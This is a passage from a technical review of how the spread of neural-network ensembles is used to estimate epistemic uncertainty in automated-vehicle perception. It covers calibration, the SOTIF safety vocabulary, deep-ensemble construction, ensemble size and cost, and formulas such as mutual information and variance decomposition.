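# Estimating epistemic uncertainty from the spread of a neural-network ensemble in safety-critical perception

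## Background: what a perception element does not know

In an automated vehicle, a perception element turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as the position of a pedestrian or the meaning of a road sign. Most perception elements today contain neural networks, and a trained network computes an output for any input, even when its training data gave no basis for one. To find such inputs, engineers commonly train several networks for the same task, run them all on the same sensor data and measure how much their outputs differ. The group of networks is called an ensemble, each network is a member, and the size of the difference is the spread. Engineers read a large spread as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to missing knowledge, for example from too little relevant training data. The most common version, the deep ensemble, dates from 2017. Gillis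 and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still rate it the gold standard for the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

### The score of a single network

A car's camera detector might report a stop sign with a score of 0.9. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built their tests around this case in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. At 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 51 metres on wet asphalt. The decision to brake must be made at least that far from the sign, and it is based on the 0.9 score.

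At the end of the network, a raw number called a logit is computed for every class on the network's list. The softmax function then turns the logits a₁ to aₙ into scores, which are positive and add up to one. The score of class k is exp(aₖ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ)). With logits of 4 for "stop sign", 1.5 for "speed limit" and 0.5 for "background", the stop sign gets a score of 0.90. Some detectors compute each class score separately, so their scores need not add up to one. The softmax formula does not include how often the detector has been right.

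A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often its detections are correct. For example, about 80% of its detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026, a review of detectors under changed conditions). Softmax scores satisfy the axioms of probability but are not guaranteed to be calibrated (*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, 2025). In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), Aravantinos and Schlicht attribute part of the problem to the training labels, which put all the probability on the correct class, so training pushes the scores towards 1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that object detectors based on deep networks are miscalibrated even on data that resemble their training data.

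Developers can correct the confidence scores using held-out images, but the correction fits only conditions like those in the images. When conditions change, a detector may be overconfident for one class or object size and underconfident for another. Even a well-calibrated score is an average over many detections. If 1,000 detections have a score of 0.9 and 100 of them are wrong, the score is perfectly calibrated, even if those 100 errors include all 20 detections of an object missing from the training data.

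The score also depends on which network training happened to produce. Training starts from random weights and ends with one of very many sets of weights that would have fitted the training images about equally well. A network from a second training run might have given the same image 0.6 instead of 0.9, and one cannot tell this from the 0.9 alone.

A network can also give a high score to an input that is unlike its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The units of a ReLU network output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by larger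 and larger factors, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to the factor. Softmax exponentiates that gap, so the score of the leading class approaches 1. The proof needs only a mild condition on the weights. Dividing all logits by a constant, a popular way to calibrate scores, does not remove the effect. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an output class does remove it, but a developer has to build the network that way.

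Camera images are a less extreme case, because pixel values have an upper limit and no image can lie infinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem does show that nothing in the architecture forces the score down on strange inputs, which matches experience with images. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two ordinary test photographs that an image classifier wrongly labelled "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with scores of 83% and 88%.

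Object detectors work with a fixed list of classes, and the software discards every detection whose score is below a confidence threshold. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) distinguishes two outcomes for an object outside the list: the detector either assigns it a listed class with a score above the threshold or ignores it. The vehicle then acts on a wrong label with a high score in the first case, while in the second there is no score to examine.

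### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose the detector gives a sign a score of only 0.5. One possible reason is that the sign is far away, the windscreen is wet, and the camera records only a few smeared red pixels. A stop sign and a red advertising board would produce the same pixels, so the image cannot show which one it is. Even a perfect network could only give the correct probability of each. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even with full knowledge of the process.

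The detector might also give "car" a score of 0.5 for a three-wheeled delivery vehicle in bright daylight. The image is clear enough for a person to identify the vehicle, but the training data contained no vehicles of that type. This uncertainty is epistemic, and training on labelled images of such vehicles would reduce it.

The score is the same in both cases, which is the main reason to look beyond it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. Someone who knows that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and considers every possible bias equally likely, also arrives at one half, because averaging over the biases removes the difference between the two states of knowledge. They concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter if a decision must be made immediately, but it does matter to anyone who can postpone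 the decision or collect more information. The sensible response to the smeared sign is to slow down and wait for a closer view. A closer view of the delivery vehicle would help little, and the developers need new training data.

Where the line runs between the two depends on what one is able to change. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, writing about structural engineering, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. The smeared sign is aleatoric for a team that has to work with the given camera and single frames. For a team that can fit a sharper lens, or add a map that contains the sign, the same uncertainty is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the general form of this argument: two classes that overlap when one measures a single feature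 can become perfectly separable once a second feature is available. They add that the richer description usually needs more training data, so that epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly treat the division as a modelling convention and not as a property of the data. An assessor who reads "epistemic uncertainty" in a test report should therefore look for what the developers held fixed: the sensor, the type of network, the list of classes. (Whether reducibility is the right criterion at all is in dispute.)

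Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also point out that epistemic uncertainty can introduce dependence among events that look independent. In perception, a gap in the training data can produce the same error in frame after frame, and in every vehicle that runs the same network, whereas motion blur may affect one frame but not the next.

### The idea of an ensemble

An ensemble uses the fact that the training data leave some questions open. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe an idealised form of this, called version space learning, in which one keeps every function that is consistent with the training data, applies them all to a new input, and accepts an answer only if they agree. The functions can disagree only where the data do not determine the answer. Nobody can enumerate all the neural networks that fit a set of driving images, but one can train a few, usually by changing the random seed, the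 number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training images. The same seed repeats the same training run if everything else is identical, and another seed leads to a different network of similar accuracy. The spread of the networks' outputs may then show where knowledge is missing.

An ensemble can give two images the same mean score but different spreads. For example, five members give one image stop-sign scores of 0.91, 0.89, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.88, and a second image scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.60. The mean is 0.90 for both, but the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of the values from their mean, is 0.01 for the first image and 0.15 for the second. Entropy, another common measure, describes how evenly probability is distributed over the classes. It is zero if one class has all the probability and greatest if all classes have the same. The smeared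 sign and the unknown vehicle can both lead to evenly distributed scores, so the entropy of one network's output cannot distinguish them, but comparing the members with each other can, at least in principle.

Papers differ in what they count as an ensemble. In the strict sense, the members of a deep ensemble share architecture and training data and differ only in the seed. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) uses three networks with different seeds, each of which outputs a probability distribution over the direction of a radar target. It treats the width of each member's distribution as aleatoric uncertainty and the variation between members as epistemic uncertainty. Vassilev and colleagues combine five ready-made detectors of different design and use the standard deviation of their stop-sign scores. They call this a heuristic surrogate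 for uncertainties that they cannot observe directly, which fairly describes the whole approach. In any ensemble, the spread reflects only differences between the members, so it stays small when they all make the same mistake (a shared error).

### The safety vocabulary

A detector can miss a stop sign against a low sun even when the camera works and the software runs as its programmers intended. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that performs inadequately or is inadequately specified. Broken parts and faulty software fall under functional safety, which ISO 26262 covers.

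The low sun in this example is a triggering condition, which is a condition of the scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. It activates a weakness the detector already had. Whether the developers have to deal with low sun depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which they designed the system, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that SOTIF work has to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios inside the ODD, whether or not the developers know about them. The hope is that estimating epistemic uncertainty will help mostly with the unknown scenarios.

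An acceptance criterion states what level of risk is reasonable for the whole system, in this case the vehicle. ISO's example is a rate of one accident per given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. Engineers use the criterion to derive a performance target for the perception element, which is a numerical limit on how often it may err. For example, in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) limit the share of wrong detections among those that a laser-scanner detector passes on, computed for each frame and then averaged over frames. Such a target does not make the detector "safe". Aravantinos and Schlicht insist that only an entire system can be safe or unsafe, never a neural network by itself.

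The detector's two most important errors are missing an object that is there and reporting one that does not exist. A false report may cause needless braking, while a miss may end in a collision. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, add that a miss leaves no trace at run time. This seriously limits ensembles. If only three of five members detect a pedestrian, the disagreement is a usable warning, but if none of them does, there is no detection whose spread one could compute.

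Reducing misses also increases false alarms, and vice versa. The detector that Taylor and colleagues tested missed 28 to 36% of objects at night when it used a confidence threshold chosen on clear days. Lower thresholds brought the misses back within a limit of 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The same conflict arises when a system rejects detections whose spread exceeds an uncertainty threshold. A stricter threshold removes more false reports, but it also creates misses. Patel and Jung point out that the motion planner, the software that plans the vehicle's path and speed, does not receive a car whose correct detection was rejected.

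### Before release and in operation

Developers use the spread for two purposes, which place different demands on it. The first is to judge the perception element before release. Developers run the ensemble on recorded or simulated scenes, as Vassilev and colleagues do with fog, low sun and partly hidden stop signs, and look for conditions in which the spread is large. They have time to run as many networks as the budget allows, and they have labels to check whether the members were wrong. A single misleading value does little harm because they are assessing whole conditions. They may then decide to collect more training data or to exclude a condition from the ODD.

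In operation, the spread serves as an alarm. The vehicle has to run all members, or a substitute that needs less computation, within the time between two frames, and it has no correct answer to compare against. Each value concerns one object at that moment, and a large one has to lead to a reaction, such as slower driving, reliance on another sensor or a handover to the driver. Aravantinos and Schlicht compare this use with the diagnostic circuits that monitor for random hardware faults. Such a mechanism detects faults rather than preventing them, so it has to detect them in time for the system to limit the consequences, and the engineers have to know what share it catches. Since a fault is either present or absent, a continuous uncertainty value is only a means of detecting it. Aravantinos and Schlicht also want faults defined more finely than "miss" or "false report", so that a missed pedestrian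 is distinguished from a missed bicycle, and an orientation error of five degrees from one of ten. An ensemble whose spread reveals misplaced boxes may be of little use against missed pedestrians, so developers have to measure the two separately on labelled data before they rely on the alarm.

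## Building the ensemble: which members, how many, at what cost

### The deep-ensemble recipe

The usual way to build an ensemble goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016; conference version 2017). Researchers had long averaged networks to improve accuracy. The paper's new step was to use the ensemble to estimate uncertainty and to compare it with Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights and are harder to train.

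The developer first chooses one architecture and a loss function that is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades a predicted probability distribution against what actually happened, and it is proper if no other distribution gets a better average grade than the true one, so exaggerating confidence does not improve the average grade. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is proper. For a quantity such as the distance to a pedestrian, the network needs two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and the loss for a true value y is (log σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), up to a constant. The first term grows with the variance, and the second is large when the variance is small but the error is large. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training with this loss gave better uncertainty estimates than training with squared error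 and using only the spread of the members' predictions.

The developer then trains M networks separately, five by default. Each starts from its own random weights and goes through the whole training set in its own random order. An optional step, adversarial training, adds images altered slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

At run time, all members process the same input, and the software averages their class probabilities. For a distance estimate, the combined mean μ* is the average of the members' means, and the combined variance is the average of σₘ² + μₘ² over the members, minus μ*². The software has to keep the individual outputs, because the spread cannot be recovered from the average. Some implementations average logits instead, as Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) do in *Asymmetric Duos*. The choice matters when members disagree. With two classes, scores of 0.99 and 0.50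 average to about 0.75 as probabilities but to 0.91 via the logits, because averaging logits gives more weight to the confident member.

### Why a new seed gives a different network

Training moves a network's weights into a basin, a region of low loss. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether different seeds lead to different basins and, more importantly, to different outputs. They compared image classifiers trained from several random starts with networks saved during a single training run and with variants made by perturbing one trained network. The independently trained networks reached similar accuracy but disagreed far more about individual images than the networks in either comparison group.

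The gap was also large on unfamiliar input. Fort and colleagues trained networks on ten classes of animals and vehicles, then showed them house numbers and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if all members output the same probabilities. It was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for networks from a single run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for the various disturbed copies. In separate tests, the initial weights contributed more to the differences than the order of the data. On graphics processors, even two runs with the same initial weights and data order did not produce identical predictions, so a developer who wants to reproduce an ensemble should archive the trained weights as well as the seeds.

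In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network early in training, changed as little as one weight in the copy, and trained both on identical data in identical order. The two networks still ended up in different loss basins. The same change made later in training did not have this effect. Networks with different weights can still produce the same outputs, because reordering a network's units doesn't change what it computes, so developers have to check diversity by comparing the members' outputs.

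Kwok and colleagues' most important finding for perception is that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. Many detectors start from weights pretrained on a large general image collection and are then fine-tuned on driving data. If all members start from the same pretrained weights, the seed changes only the initial weights of the newly added layers and the data order. Zhou and colleagues note that such members tend to settle in the same basin, and that ensembling them gains much less than ensembling networks trained from scratch. In a test report, "five different seeds" can therefore mean five networks trained from scratch or five similar ones fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

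One remedy is to repeat the pretraining as well. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, did this three times for a vision transformer, a large image classifier. Accuracy rose from 80.67% for one network to 82.19% for the ensemble, a modest gain for three full training pipelines. Kwok and colleagues suggest instead disturbing the pretrained weights more strongly before or during fine-tuning, which would take less compute.

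Varying the image augmentation (such as random crops and colour changes) can also make members more diverse. *ST-LoRA* (2026) tested this on farm-image segmentation, with members that differ only in small correction matrices added to shared weights. It reports that these members were less diverse than fully fine-tuned ones under a constant learning rate. Augmentation made both kinds more diverse, and by one measure the members with small corrections were then more diverse than the fully fine-tuned ones.

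### Other ways to make members differ

If the ensemble members differ only in their random seeds, the spread reflects how much the result of training depends on chance when the data and architecture are fixed. This is only part of what the developers do not know. Other sources of variation, such as different training data or architectures, add to the spread, but each also changes what the spread measures.

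A developer can give each member a resampled training set, a method called bagging. Each set contains N images drawn at random with replacement from the N available. A given image has a (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37%, chance of being left out, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct images. The spread then also reflects how strongly an output depends on particular training images. If only one image shows a road sweeper, the chance that all five members train on it is about 10% (0.63⁵). Usually only some members will have seen it, and the spread on road sweepers will include the difference between their outputs and the others'. Bagging reduces accuracy, though, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues kept the full data set for every member after observing worse results with it. They reasoned that deep networks generally do better with more data.

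Training members on entirely different data, for example from different cities, increases the ensemble's diversity further. Disagreement between these members can reveal that an output depends on where the data came from. But each member is weaker outside its own region, so disagreement may only mean that one member wasn't trained on data from the region in question. If members use different sensors, their spread includes aleatoric uncertainty, because the sensors provide different information. In fog, for example, even perfect camera and radar networks would give the same car different probabilities. Each member is also less accurate than a network that uses both sensors.

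Combining different architectures avoids some of the biases that networks of one design share. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which combinations of differently pretrained models outperformed narrower ensembles. But networks of different designs also differ in overall accuracy and in the scale of their scores, and both differences affect the spread. Suppose that four detectors give any clearly visible stop sign a score of 0.95, and a fifth, equally reliable at finding signs, gives 0.75. The standard deviation is then 0.08 for every clear sign, even though there is no epistemic uncertainty about it. The five ready-made detectors used by Vassilev and colleagues could have this problem. Developers can reduce the effect by calibrating each detector on the same held-out images, and they should report the spread on familiar,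 correctly detected objects as a baseline.

Calibration does not remove differences in accuracy, and the members of a less accurate ensemble disagree more simply because they make more mistakes. Fort and colleagues give a formula for how often two classifiers would disagree if their errors were independent. With ten classes, two classifiers that are each 90% accurate would disagree on 19% of images, and two that are each 64% accurate would disagree on 58%. For this reason, Fort and colleagues divided their diversity score by the error rate.

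When members differ in size, their average also needs to be weighted. Zhou and colleagues paired a large classifier with a small one that added only 10 to 20% more computation. With weights tuned on held-out data, the pair usually outperformed the large network alone, but equal weights made very uneven pairs clearly worse. Zhou and colleagues computed uncertainty from the combined score rather than from disagreement between the members, and two members would give a poor estimate of spread anyway.

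Finally, developers can add a term to the loss that rewards members for differing. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes ensembles with "repulsive" terms that act on the weights or on the outputs. The spread then depends partly on how strong the developers choose to make this term, and a strong term can push members away from correct answers. There is also some evidence against treating diversity as a goal in itself, though it concerns image quality rather than uncertainty. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of image generators, made the members more diverse by enlarging their random initial weights, but the combined images did not improve. Training members on different subsets of the data helped mainly when the individual models were weak.

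### How many members

Ensembles customarily have five members, and there is little reason to train more for the averaged prediction, because Gillis and Trappenberg note diminishing returns beyond that number. More members can still improve the estimate of the spread, which comes from a small sample. The M members are draws from all the networks that the training procedure could have produced, so their standard deviation only approximates that of a very large ensemble.

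For roughly normally distributed outputs, such as distances, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from M members is about 1/√(2(M − 1)), or 50% for 3 members, 35% for 5, 24% for 10, 14% for 25 and 10% for 51. The standard deviation of five members lies between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true value in 95% of cases, and that of 25 members between 0.72 and 1.28 times. If two objects have the same true spread and their estimates are independent, one five-member estimate exceeds the other by a factor of more than 2.5 about one time in ten. Ranking individual objects by a five-member spread is therefore rather unreliable. Class scores are bounded by 0 and 1 and often lie close to those limits, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

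The vehicle runs the same five ensemble members on every frame, so if they happen to agree too closely about some type of object, they will do so each time it appears. Longer recordings therefore do not average this error out. When developers assess the ensemble in a condition such as fog before release, they should train a second ensemble, or leave out one member at a time, and check whether the result holds.

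A small ensemble can also miss a disagreement that a larger one would probably reveal. If one training run in ten would produce a network that mistakes a certain trailer for a bridge, the chance that an ensemble contains no such network is 0.9⁵, or 59%, with five members and 7% with 25.

Dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of members, M, rather than by M − 1, understates the variance by a fraction 1/M on average, which is a fifth for five members. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) divides by M for an ensemble of ten, which understates the variance by a tenth. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) divides by one less than the number of samples when computing the variance of repeated dropout passes. For the stop sign with scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.60, the standard deviation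 is 0.15 with the first formula and 0.17 with the second. By default, NumPy's standard-deviation function divides by M and PyTorch's divides by M − 1. The choice of formula does not change the order of objects by spread as long as every object has the same number of members, but a threshold set with one formula or ensemble size does not carry over to another.

### Computing cost and cheaper substitutes

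A deep ensemble of M networks needs M times as much training, memory for weights and computation per frame as a single network. Parallel hardware shortens the wait but, as Tangsali and colleagues point out, doesn't reduce the total computation or storage. These demands are mostly manageable before release, but often not in a vehicle, where the perception software already uses much of the available computing power. Developers have therefore proposed many substitutes that share weights among the members.

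The simplest alternative to training several networks is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. If the software keeps dropout on at run time and processes each image several times, the outputs vary, and each pass can be treated as an ensemble member. This requires training and storing only one network, but ten passes take about as much run-time computation as ten networks. The passes also stay close to that one trained network, and how much they differ depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

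In other designs, the members share a trunk, the large first part of the network, and each has its own final layers, called a head. Each extra head adds little computation, but all the heads receive the same features and can differ only in how they use them. The heads also need different initial weights. In *Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery* (2025), a study of seabed photographs, heads whose weights all started at one were still identical after training. Zhou and colleagues describe the benefits of such designs as weaker and less consistent than those of deep ensembles, and on some tests a single network did better.

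BatchEnsemble keeps one weight matrix W per layer and gives member i two short vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ. The member's own matrix is W multiplied, entry by entry, by rᵢsᵢᵀ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each extra member adds 2,000 parameters instead of a million. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues trained networks on the same ten classes as Fort and colleagues and tested them on house numbers. The divergence between members was 0.277 for a deep ensemble, 0.122 for dropout and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble, whose members were nearly the same network. Zamyatin and colleagues add that the method's inventors used larger networks and much longer training, and did not report diversity, so the result may not hold at every scale. Forcing the vectors apart does not seem to be an easy fix, since *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*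 (2026) found no benefit from starting them at right angles to each other or penalising overlap.

Lafage and colleagues compared several substitutes on a driving task, labelling every pixel in the MUAD data set, with four members for each ensemble and ten passes for dropout. They also tested three other designs. Packed-Ensembles split one network into separate small ones that run side by side. MIMO trains a single network to process several images at once and give an answer for each. Masksembles switch units off as dropout does, but with a fixed set of masks. In the results below, mIoU is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over classes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel from outside the training distribution gets a higher uncertainty value than a familiar one, where 50% is chance. The last column gives the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged when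 the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Method | mIoU (%) | AUROC (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.55 | 81.34 | 57.20 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.93 | 84.03 | 51.40 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 71.87 | 82.56 | 52.97 |
| MIMO | 70.95 | 80.09 | 59.28 |
| Dropout | 68.80 | 83.16 | 49.32 |
| Masksembles | 67.62 | 83.28 | 48.42 |
| BatchEnsemble | 64.88 | 83.36 | 48.00 |

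The deep ensemble is best in the first two columns. Packed-Ensembles, with a quarter of the deep ensemble's weights, keep the accuracy of a single network and about half of the gain in AUROC. The three methods with the fewest false alarms label the scene worst, and BatchEnsemble, which has the fewest, loses nearly seven points of mIoU. A developer would hardly accept that loss for fewer false alarms. Even the deep ensemble is less than three points of AUROC ahead of a single network, and more than half of the familiar pixels would set off the alarm at this setting. The figures measure how well each method detects unfamiliar pixels, not how much its members differ.

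The ranking depends on the task. Tangsali and colleagues found that dropout predicted simulated air pressure over car bodies about as accurately as a five-member ensemble for familiar body shapes, and more accurately for estate cars, which were missing from the training data. In Lafage and colleagues' tests with a vision transformer, Packed-Ensembles were less accurate than a single network and worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

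Another option is distillation, in which developers train one network to reproduce the outputs of a finished ensemble. If the network learns only the average, the spread is lost, because an average score of 0.90 is the same training target whether all members agree or one differs sharply from the rest. Developers can train a second output to predict the spread, but this is only a single network's estimate of how the ensemble would have behaved. On unfamiliar objects, where the estimate matters most, it has no more support from training data than any other output.

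### One member per frame

A vehicle usually sees an object in many successive frames, so it can also run one ensemble member per frame, in turn, and average the outputs over the sequence. Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, call this a deep ensemble spread over time (DESOT). Each frame requires only as much computation as a single network.

Meding and colleagues tested DESOT on traffic signs from European roads. The five ensemble members were small classifiers of identical design (ResNet18), trained on single images. The test set had about 30,000 sequences of 11 frames, recorded at 15 frames per second, in which human annotators had located the sign and a tracker had followed it. The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the single network also averaged its outputs over all 11 frames. They report accuracies of 97.60% for DESOT,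 97.64% for the full ensemble and 97.34% for the single network. Most of the improvement came from using a sequence instead of one frame, since the single network reached only 94.85% on one frame. On 625 sequences of rare signs, DESOT scored 89.5%, the full ensemble 89.4% and the single network 87.7%.

To test the detection of unfamiliar signs, they used a class of signs absent from training and raised an alarm when the entropy of the averaged output exceeded a threshold. The F1 score, which combines the share of unfamiliar signs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.886 for both DESOT and the full ensemble, and 0.855 for the single network. Calibrating the scores with held-out images removed much of this lead, raising the single network to 0.880 and DESOT only to 0.887. For this task, a calibrated single network that averages over frames performs nearly as well as DESOT,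 so a developer should include one in any comparison.

The study tested the entropy of the average rather than the spread, which DESOT makes harder to obtain. Only one member sees each frame, so the output may change between frames because the member changed or because the sign grew larger and sharper. A full cycle of five members takes a third of a second, in which a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 4.5 metres. An object visible in only one frame gets a single network's output and no spread. The method also depends on a tracker that matches the object correctly between frames. It saves computation rather than memory, because the vehicle has to store all five members, and Meding and colleagues expect at least two would have to be loaded at a time.

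## Computing the spread for classes, distances, boxes and pixels

Ensemble members can output class probabilities, distances, boxes or a label for every pixel, and each kind of output needs its own formula for the spread. With boxes, the software must also work out which ones belong to the same object before comparing them.

### Class probabilities

Let pₘ(c) be the probability that member m gives to class c, and p̄(c) the average over all M members. If only one class matters, such as stop signs, the standard deviation of that class's probability across the members is usually enough. It is the square root of (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ(c) − p̄(c))², has the same scale as the probabilities and cannot exceed 0.5. However, it can miss disagreement about other classes. For example, the standard deviation for "car" is zero if every member gives "car" a probability of 0.5, even if half of the members give the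 remaining 0.5 to "lorry" and the other half give it to "pedestrian".

Adding up the variances (the squared standard deviations) of all classes avoids this problem and gives 0.125 in the example. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, used this sum with ensembles of 100 networks that forecast El Niño. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). The averaged prediction's Brier score is lower than the members' average Brier score by exactly the summed variance, whichever class is correct. A large spread therefore means that averaging helped a lot compared with using a typical member, but the averaged prediction may still be wrong.

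A cruder measure is the share of dissenting votes, which is the fraction of members whose highest-scoring class differs from the ensemble's most common choice. It needs only predicted labels, so it also works for purchased detectors that output no scores. But five members can produce only the values 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and the measure ignores how confident each member was. For example, if five members give "stop sign" scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.60, the measure is 0% even though the last member is much less confident than the others.

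The usual measure for class probabilities is mutual information. The entropy of a prediction p is H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), and the mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) treat the entropy of the members' averaged prediction as the total uncertainty, the average of the members' individual entropies as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part. The table shows three ensembles, each with four members, choosing between "stop sign" and "no stop sign". Values are in nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms.

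| Members' stop-sign scores | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

An ensemble whose four members all output 0.5 and one that splits two against two have the same average prediction, 0.5, and therefore the same total uncertainty. But the mutual information is zero when the members agree that the image is ambiguous and large when they make confident, conflicting predictions. The mutual information is also zero when all four members output 0.99, whether the object is a stop sign or a red advertising board, because the formula does not include the correct answer.

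Mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or of the number of members, whichever is smaller, so with five members it is at most 1.61 nats. Some software uses base-2 logarithms and reports bits, and one nat is 1.44 bits, so a threshold is meaningless without its unit. For detectors that compute each class score s separately, developers can treat each class as a yes-or-no question with probabilities s and 1 − s and compute its mutual information.

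Mutual information grows roughly with the square of the standard deviation. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) replaces the entropy with a second-order approximation around the average prediction, which makes the mutual information roughly half the sum, over all classes, of the variance of p(c) divided by p̄(c). For example, the two stop-sign images from the background section both have a mean score of 0.90, but their standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.15, and their mutual information is 0.001 and 0.099 nats. Dividing by the average also gives more weight to improbable classes, so a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes 25 times as much for a class with an average of 0.02 as for one with an average of 0.5. This helps if the improbable class is "pedestrian" and the members' small scores are meaningful, but it also amplifies noise.

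Critics object that mutual information can stay low when members give diffuse but different probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg describe alternatives that compare members in pairs. One averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ(c) ln(pᵢ(c)/pⱼ(c)), over all M² ordered pairs. For the ensemble that splits two against two, this gives 2.25 nats. If the members become more confident, with scores of 0.9999 and 0.0001, it rises to 4.60, while the mutual information rises only from 0.637 to 0.692. The divergence has no upper limit, so one member that gives a class almost no probability can dominate the result. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded but less sensitive, and its average over the pairs is 0.32 nats for the original four scores. Gillis and Trappenberg leave open which measure works best, since that depends on the ensemble and on how the new data differ from the training data. All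 of these measures take little computation for five members, so developers can test several on their own labelled data.

### Distances and other measured quantities

In the recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the combined variance of a distance estimate is the average of σₘ² + μₘ² over the members, minus μ*². The average of μₘ² minus μ*² is the variance of the members' means, so this total variance splits into two parts:

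(1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ*)²

The law of total variance splits the ensemble's predictive variance into two parts. The average of the members' variances represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means, which is the spread, represents epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five members estimate the distance to a car as 20.1, 19.8, 20.4, 19.7 and 20.0 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The average of their variances is 0.25 square metres. The mean distance is 20.0 metres, and the squared deviations from it are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16, 0.09 and 0, which average 0.06 square metres. The total variance is the sum of these two averages, 0.31 square metres. Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots to return to the original unit, which gives 0.50 metres for the aleatoric part, 0.24 for the epistemic part and 0.56 for the total. The standard deviations don't add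 up to the total as the variances do. The sum of the variances is exact only if the software divides by M when it computes the variance of the means. With M − 1, the epistemic part would be 0.075 square metres.

Networks that output only a distance have no σₘ², so the developers get the spread but no estimate of the aleatoric part. This matters in fog, where five members might all estimate 20.0 metres, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The spread would then be zero even though the estimate is poor.

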